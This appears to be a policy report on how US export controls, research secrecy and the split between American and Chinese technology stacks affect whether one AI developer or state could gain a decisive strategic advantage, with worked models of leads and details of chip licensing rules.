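# Export controls, secrecy and separate technology stacks as limits on a single dominant AI developer

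## What a dominant AI developer would be, and what could stop one

A dominant AI developer is a company, a state or a joint project that has gained a decisive strategic advantage through artificial intelligence, or is about to. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition, including military opposition. As of December 2026, nobody has one. The United States leads in AI, followed by China, and both are far ahead of every other country. Three developments affect whether either country, or a company in one of them, could gain such an advantage: export controls on chips and AI models, secrecy about research and capabilities, and the gradual separation of American and Chinese technology. Any of these that keeps one actor from dominating may help another to do so.

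### A decisive advantage and lesser leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom also asked whether the holder of such an advantage would go on to form a "singleton". His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes a singleton as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, and adds that this agency could carry out the wishes of many people or of a few. States could therefore, in principle, form a singleton by agreement rather than conquest.

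*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, proposes a criterion that is easier to test than world domination, namely the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than one's own while continuing one's own development. This criterion suits the subject because export controls attempt the same thing on a smaller scale. Including political will is more doubtful, since a new government may have a different will and will still have the ability.

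People easily mistake lesser leads for a decisive one. Nvidia, the American chip designer, accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Yet the US government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips. A hugely capable product would not be enough either. Grace notes that the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would control different copies.

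A benchmark lead is a higher score on standard tests of AI ability. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A seven-month lead is commercially valuable, but it would be decisive only if it let the leader do something in that time that the follower could not later undo.

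Temporary military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers favoured a preventive war. As pimpale recounts, President Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union built bombers and then missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still face nuclear deterrence. Only a state with a "strategic monopoly", which would have escaped that deterrence too, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

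Researchers disagree about whether AI could carry anyone that far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which AI systems that do AI research make a small lead self-reinforcing. The researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's summary, argued instead that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. Rivals would also try to stop the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists theft of the leader's models, sabotage and even physical attack as steps a state might take if it feared subjection.

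### What a developer needs, and what a border can stop

Building a leading AI model takes chips, electricity, algorithms, data, skilled people and money. Customs officers can stop only some of these.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development for a government to control. An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models, and computing power is the amount of calculation an actor can use for that purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips suit government control. Large clusters are hard to hide, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Inspectors can count chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. The obvious gap is remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a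 network without owning or importing them.

Algorithms, data and finished models are harder to control at a border than physical goods, because they can be copied as files for almost nothing. A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever has the weights can run it. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A developer can keep algorithms, data and weights secret, but export controls cannot recover them once they have leaked.

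A government can limit a developer's access to skilled people by refusing visas, though talent is hard to measure and civil liberties limit how far a democracy can go. Money moves more freely, but a developer that cannot buy chips loses the main use for it. Epoch AI puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies with published breakdowns.

Electricity is the input where China, the follower, has the advantage. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike export controls, this delay was not imposed by a foreign government.

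A developer's effective computing power is the computing power of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a follower has a tenth as many chips as the leader but its algorithms are twice as efficient, it has a fifth of the leader's effective computing power. Chip controls limit how many chips the follower can get, while secrecy keeps the leader's algorithmic improvements from reaching it.

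### How an AI chip comes into being

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei design AI chips. Most designers own no factory, so they send their plans to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all the world's leading AI chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. According to Epoch AI, this memory costs more than any other part of the chip. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats packaging as high technology in its own right because it determines bandwidth, power use and how many working units come out.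 Developers train and run their models on thousands of the finished chips in data centres, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts. Memory is currently the main bottleneck, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027.

Akimitsu measured how concentrated supply is at each step using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the suppliers' market shares and multiplies by 10,000. A single supplier scores 10,000, and four equal ones score 2,500. Use of the leading AI models scores about 1,150, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. The figure for models is only a rough proxy, because it rests on one platform's traffic. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is almost nine for models and barely more than one for packaging. The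 hardware behind AI has several chokepoints, meaning supplies that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace.

A supplier that controls a chokepoint can do more harm by refusing to sell than by raising its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price adds roughly θ% to that cost. Some chips need the metal gallium in such tiny amounts that θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise hardly matters, but they can't be made without it.

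### The actors in December 2026

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. No single company dominates, though. Akimitsu's index for the organisations that produce frontier models was near 490 in 2025, which is very low. Grouping the same organisations by country gives about 5,500 for 2026, on a partial year's data, because almost all of them are American or Chinese. Strong competition between companies can therefore coexist with dominance by two countries.

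The most important US office here is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Beijing's aims differ somewhat from Washington's. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and public services, and that they are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Some Chinese developers are pursuing it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a mid-2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that Zhipu's founder reaffirmed that goal in a July memo to staff.

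American AI developers could not work without suppliers in places that have no leading developer of their own. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung. Japan provides materials, above all silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis from closelooknet, puts the Japanese share of these above 90%, though that figure should be treated with caution. Together with the United States, these places form a bloc, a group of states that share AI suppliers and rules. China and its partners form another. Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency. America's apparent strength in chips is largely the bloc's, and American controls on chipmaking depend on allies' cooperation.

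### Export controls, secrecy and balkanisation

An export control is a rule that forbids sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons, or requires a licence to do so. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. It and several allies also restrict exports of the machines that make chips.

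A secrecy regime consists of the laws, company rules and security measures that keep AI research, weights or capabilities from outsiders. Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that openness makes the race closer and a small group less likely to capture the benefits, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. Secrecy should have the opposite effect, at least while it holds. A competitor can get around it by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. Some developers choose to publish their weights instead, as open-weight models that anyone may download and run.

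Balkanisation is the split of one shared technology stack into separate ones that do not work together. A technology stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on: chipmaking tools, chips, programming software, data centres, models and standards. A split can become harder to reverse through lock-in, when past investment makes switching to a better option too costly. The split is far from complete. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models.

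### Slowing the follower, slowing the leader, adding a second source

The leader is the actor with the most capable AI at a given time, and the follower is the closest actor behind it. A measure can slow the follower, slow the leader, or create a second source that the leader does not control.

American chip controls slow China, the follower in AI. They can do this because the United States and its allies control the chokepoints in chipmaking. Such controls usually slow the follower, since a state able to withhold the best chips is likely to be one whose own companies already have them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The controls do not explain all of that difference, since American companies also had far more to spend, but Rhodium Group reports that Chinese developers name the shortage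 of computing power as a core constraint. Slowing the follower makes its dominance less likely, but also weakens the actor best placed to check the leader.

China's controls on gallium put pressure on the leader. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licenses for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu notes that the price outside China then rose sharply. The rise shows that the follower has a chokepoint of its own, though it is not evidence that any American AI project ran late. A measure that did delay the leader would narrow the gap and make the leader's dominance less likely.

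Huawei's Ascend chips are the second source. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the company now has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain. A second source can reduce the risk of dominance even while it lags, because the leader can no longer halt the follower's work by refusing to sell. How much it reduces the risk depends on volume, which is small so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The US controls that slowed China's developers also brought Huawei customers who could not buy better chips elsewhere.

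## How a lead is measured and when it could become decisive

Comparisons of finished models put the American lead over China at about seven months, but they do not show how much of it comes from having more chips and how much from better algorithms. A short formula gives each contribution in months.

### The length of a lead

Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, and the follower's algorithms are as efficient as the leader's were t years ago. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of G_A every year, the leader's algorithms are G_A^t times as efficient as the follower's, and its effective computing power is R × G_A^t times as large.

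To reach the leader's present position, the follower has to grow by that factor. Its hardware grows by a factor of G_C a year and its algorithms by G_A, so in L years its effective computing power grows by (G_C × G_A)^L. Setting this equal to R × G_A^t and taking logarithms gives the lead in years:

L = (ln R + t ln G_A) / ln(G_C × G_A)

Chip controls lengthen the lead by raising R, and secrecy does so by raising t. If hardware and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, for example, effective computing power would grow ninefold a year.

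| Hardware advantage (R) | Algorithmic lag in years (t) | Lead (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| 3.1 | 0.5 | about 9 months |
| 3.1 | 1 | about 12 months |
| 10 | 0.5 | about 16 months |

On its own, a half-year lag in algorithms puts the follower only three months behind, because growth in its own hardware makes up part of the difference. Tripling the leader's hardware advantage, R, adds six months whatever the starting point. Going from R = 10 to R = 30 therefore adds the same time as going from 1 to 3, although it means denying the follower a far larger share of the chips it would need to keep up.

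Faster progress shortens a lead in time, but each month of the lead then represents a larger advantage in effective computing power. If hardware and algorithms each improved ninefold a year, the lead for R = 3.1 and t = 0.5 would fall from nine months to six, while the leader's effective computing power would rise from about five times the follower's to about nine times.

Real leads differ from the formula's result for several reasons. Two chips with the same rated speed can differ in their memory and links to other chips, so a follower with inferior chips may be further behind than R indicates. The number of chips in one project can matter more than the national total. If the leader has ten times as many chips but divides them equally among five companies, and the follower pools all its chips, the leader's largest project is only twice the size of the follower's. A follower that stole the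 leader's algorithms would immediately cut t to zero and the lead from nine months to six, and one that stole the weights could run the leader's model at once. Growth rates can also differ. If the follower's hardware only doubled each year, it would need about 11 months instead of nine to reach the leader's present position, and R would rise by half every year.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes three meanings of a lead. The capability gap is the distance between two developers' AI at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving. If both developers' AI grows at the same constant rate, the calendar lag and the catch-up time are equal.

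When a follower learns from the leader, the time it is behind can differ from the time it would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan describes a scenario where the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. With as much computing power as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any country, but they give a reason to doubt that a follower a few months behind could do as well alone.

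### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula treats growth rates as constants. AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, so a developer with better AI may also improve faster.

A small example shows how such feedback affects a lead. Each step of progress triples effective computing power. Without feedback, both developers gain one step every six months, so a leader one step ahead stays one step ahead. With feedback, a developer above level 0, the point at which AI starts to help, gains one step plus half its current level every six months. The leader starts at level 0 and the follower at −1.

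| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's effective computing power, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 24 | 8.1 | 4.75 | 41 |

The follower reaches each capability level six months after the leader throughout, while the leader's capability advantage grows from threefold to about fortyfold. Feedback that works equally well for both developers therefore widens the capability gap without changing the time lag.

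A lead measured in time grows when the leader speeds up and the follower does not. Suppose the leader starts nine months ahead and then doubles its pace, while the follower keeps to the old pace. After a year, the follower is where the leader was ten and a half months earlier, so the calendar lag has grown only slightly. But the follower would need 21 months at its own pace to reach the leader's present level.

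The feedback from better AI to faster research can also fade. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how better AI speeds up research, after a delay, while each further improvement becomes harder. If the difficulty grows as fast as the boost from AI, the pace stays constant and the original formula applies. Effective computing power may also be a poor guide to capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that if steady gains in capability require exponentially more effective computing power, even exponential growth in that power produces only slow progress.

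Chips also affect the strength of the feedback, because researchers need them to test ideas. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. By that rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research chips would work at about a third of the leader's speed. The model starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months, so a three-month lead that means little at the start would mean a great deal near the end.

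### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct public evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident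 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check METR's central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers build AI, but the redactions also hid how fast its own work was progressing. The published scores cover well-specified tasks and are close to the highest the benchmarks can measure. METR could not say how far the gains extend to messier work. It also studied only one company, so its figures do not show whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer.

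The acceleration may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this could raise the pace for a while without any feedback, and METR itself thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The conclusion also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models do not.

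Doubling overall progress would require a much larger change in how fast researchers work. In the worked example, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of progress into one, which is 81-fold growth. If hardware still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a similar speed-up in algorithmic progress of 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty. Experiments need chips as well as people, so Cotra squares that factor and gets a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra then settles on roughly ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

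That estimate is fragile. In a calculation METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa started with an eightfold rise in code output. If researchers had spent half their time coding, one standard economic model gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa added that the new code may be wordier or less valuable than the old, and that colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion. AI has very probably begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of several.

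### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument for a decisive lead its best-known form in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. If AI progress becomes explosive, Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar route to a strategic monopoly, although they advise states against attempting it. The argument needs four premises:

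1. AI will take over AI research and speed it up many times over.
2. The follower will not obtain the leader's advances in time.
3. The leader will turn better AI into better weapons, in quantity, before its rivals can respond.
4. Those weapons will overcome even a nuclear-armed rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, which together would do the work of a million people. But they consider only a tenfold overall speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year, so their example already leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks.

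The bottlenecks are still real. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists diminishing returns, the time it takes to train each new model from scratch and the computing cost of experiments, and concludes that none of them is decisive. According to Amadori and colleagues, some proponents expect AI to ease shortages of computing power by speeding up the design and production of chips. Better chips would still have to be manufactured, and new data centres would still need electricity. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot examine the analysis because Anthropic redacted it. A twofold acceleration is plausible on present evidence, but nobody has shown that a tenfold one is possible.

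Diffusion is the main reason to doubt that the follower would be left behind. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that leads in AI do not last. But the gap shrank before the acceleration that METR measured, and small differences in percentage scores are weak evidence of differences in research ability.

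Diffusion may also be too slow to offset strong feedback. Suppose the follower recovers a tenth of the gap each month, close to the rate in Gan's scenario, and the leader's research outpaces the follower's by one unit a month. The gap settles at ten units, where the two effects cancel. If the leader's margin doubles to two units a month, the gap grows to twenty. Diffusion can therefore hold the gap steady only if the leader's margin stops growing, which it would not do under strong feedback.

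Aschenbrenner's main evidence on weapons is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a short lead in AI could produce a comparable advantage.

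The comparison leaves out deployment. The coalition fought with weapons it had already built in large numbers and trained its crews to use. A developer with a brilliant drone design has no such force until someone tests the design, builds factories and produces the drones. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow this down and expects robot factories to overcome them, but those factories take time to build too. Some experts doubt that AI will produce any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others, though they expect it to automate much human work. Amadori and colleagues call this view the replacement doctrine.

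Cyberweapons are the exception, because a developer can copy and use software immediately. A leader with superhuman hacking skill might disable a rival's power grid and much of its military without building any factories. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a weapon among those that leave nuclear deterrence intact. Amadori and colleagues note the more worrying possibility that cyberattacks could disable the means of retaliation. The fastest route to a decisive lead would work only if they could, and an attacker could hardly test this in advance.

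Overcoming nuclear deterrence is the most demanding step. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage them, and that mass-produced interceptors could stop whatever remained. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped about 99% of 300 missiles. But at that rate three missiles would get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, each could destroy a city. The attacker would need near-perfect results and would have to be confident of them beforehand. The United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible. The rival would also have time to add warheads, hide them better or sabotage the leader's AI project.

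AI might eventually remove each of these obstacles, but a lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI removed nearly all of them before the follower caught up. Aschenbrenner's time scales vary with his assumptions. A lead of one to three years could match the coalition's advantage over Iraq, a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and months would suffice only in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace. In the worked example, raising R from 3.1 to 10 adds about six months to the lead. That changes little if dominance takes a lead of several years, but it could be enough if dominance takes about one year. Chip controls meant to prevent Chinese dominance could then make American dominance possible.

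## How controls on chips and chipmaking machines work

Chip controls increase the leader's hardware advantage, R in the formula, by blocking individual shipments. In the United States, BIS decides most of these cases under the Export Administration Regulations, which set out when a seller needs a licence.

### One sale, from order to licence

Suppose the American chip designer AMD wants to sell its MI325X AI chip to a cloud company in Shanghai. AMD first has to classify the chip under the export regulations, which sort controlled goods by number. 3A090 covers AI chips above certain performance limits, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Products that belong under another number but exceed the same limits carry the suffix ".z" and need the same licences.

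The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Under the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip belongs in the top category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 1,307 × 16, or about 20,900, more than four times that limit. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also belongs in the top category if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could escape the limit by selling the same computing power as several small chips. The next category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips.

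AMD then checks the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so the chip needs a licence to go there. A sale to a German company would not need a licence unless the company's parent was Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement has applied since November 2023 to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever they operate.

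The rules also depend on who the buyer is and how it will use the goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence even for goods that others may buy freely, and other rules restrict sales for military use or for Chinese supercomputers. A licence exception lets a seller export without applying for a licence if the sale meets set conditions. BIS offers one for certain weaker chips, but none covers an MI325X bound for a Shanghai data centre, so AMD has to apply for a licence.

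How officials treat a license application depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which its memory supplies data, below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

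AMD's chip passes on both counts. An otherwise identical chip that performed 1,313 trillion operations a second would have a TPP of 21,008 and face a presumption of denial, though it would be only half a percent faster, a difference no developer would notice. Any numerical limit has this problem and gives designers a good reason to build chips that fall just under it.

Passing the performance test only gets AMD's application considered. AMD must also certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and AMD must list remote users from China and several other countries. A US-based laboratory with no stake in the sale then tests samples from each shipment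 in the United States. Even if all these conditions are met, BIS and the other reviewing agencies can refuse the application.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If AMD shipped the same chip from a warehouse in Singapore, or sold it to the Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary, the presumption of denial would apply.

The 50% cap is designed to preserve part of the American lead. If American customers have received 400,000 units of a model, Chinese customers can receive at most 200,000. In the earlier worked example, a twofold hardware advantage would give a lead of about four months. The actual advantage would be larger because American developers can also buy newer chips that China cannot. But the cap applies to each product separately and does not limit China's total.

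### Reaching chips made abroad

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips in Taiwan, so controls on goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to certain goods made abroad. It applies when specified US technology or software went directly into the product or the factory equipment that made it, and the product is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

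In October 2023, BIS put two Chinese AI chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Foundries then needed a BIS licence to send them chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If TSMC makes chips for one of these designers, it uses etching and deposition machines from American companies such as Lam Research and Applied Materials. TSMC therefore needs American permission to ship the chips from Taiwan to China, even though neither TSMC nor the designer is American and the chips never enter the United States.

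BIS has since extended this method to other products. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added eight classification entries and revised eight more, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The rule also brought more foreign-made goods under US law. South Korea's memory makers were among the foreign companies affected.

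American law works best on foreign companies in America's own bloc, which comply because they have a lot to lose. TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and customers, and BIS could restrict its access to American goods. A Chinese factory that has already lost that access has less reason to comply, and BIS cannot easily inspect it. If the factory eventually replaces its American equipment and software, the rule will no longer apply to its products.

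### How quickly each kind of denial works

A government can deny a follower finished chips, the machines to make them, or something in between. The choice affects how soon the follower feels a shortage and how long it lasts.

Suppose a follower has 100 units of computing power. It imports 60 units' worth of chips every year and makes 20 at home in the first year, and it plans to double home production annually with imported machines. A ban on machines holds home production at 20. If no chips wear out, its computing power at the end of each year would be:

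| Control | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 420 | 1,020 |
| Ban on finished chips | 120 | 240 | 720 |
| Ban on chipmaking machines | 180 | 340 | 500 |
| Both bans | 120 | 160 | 200 |

The ban on chipmaking machines has no effect in the first year, but by the fifth it sets the follower back more than the ban on chips does. This assumes the follower cannot build its own machines. If it learned to build them in year four, much of the long-term effect would disappear.

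EUV machines are the hardest to replace, because developing them took ASML about two decades. Older deep ultraviolet machines, which use light of a longer wavelength, are less of a chokepoint because China already owns many and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make them. A government can make the controls work faster by banning maintenance as well as sales. Lithography machines need regular servicing and spare parts, so the output of existing factories would start to fall rather than just stop growing.

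Denying access to foundries takes effect within months. A 2020 rule aimed at Huawei stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips that September, and Huawei had to rely on its stockpile until a Chinese foundry could take over. How long such a ban remains effective depends on how good the targeted country's own foundries become, which ultimately depends on the machines they can get. Restrictions on chip design software are weaker, because designers can keep using the copies they already have. BIS imposed such restrictions on China in May 2025 and lifted them about five weeks later.

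High-bandwidth memory falls between chips and chipmaking machines. A chip designer with a stockpile of memory can carry on for a while, but once it runs out, the designer can't finish its AI chips, even if the follower can produce the processors itself. The effect lasts until domestic memory makers catch up, which is a difficult manufacturing problem but doesn't require reproducing the entire supply chain behind an EUV machine.

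A ban on finished chips stops new deliveries at once, but the follower keeps every chip it already owns. The ban is also easy to reverse, since a new licensing policy can restart sales immediately. A follower that rents computing loses access as soon as the data centre ends the contract. But it can sign another contract just as quickly, and there is no shipment for customs to inspect.

### From a Dutch licence to the H200

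The most durable of these controls is the one that keeps EUV machines out of China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC. The machine had too little American content for US law to block the sale, so American officials lobbied the Dutch instead. The licence expired in mid-2019, the Dutch did not renew it, and no EUV machine has gone to China since.

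On 7 October 2022, BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips, the computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. The rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, met both tests. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but needed no licence because its links carried only 400 gigabytes a second.

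The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link-speed test in October 2023 and added the density test, which brought the A800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the restrictions on machines, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licensing for some chipmaking equipment that year. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

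In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control where AI computing power went in the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into what commentators called three tiers:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could obtain chips almost without restriction.
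- Most other countries, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, faced national caps. The basic allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that met security conditions could apply for more.
- China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial.

American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build in the middle tier, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The framework would therefore have restricted the leader's companies and many countries that were far from becoming the follower. It would probably have kept the largest AI projects in the United States and its closest allies. It also included a control on the weights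 of some advanced models.

The framework never took effect in practice. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, most of its requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. This made it unclear whether an older rule, the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, still applied, because the framework had moved that rule into a different part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) recount that exporters asked BIS about the older requirement. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied.

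US policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, even though the chip was below the published limits. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. The January 2026 rule with the 21,000 limit put this decision into the regulations.

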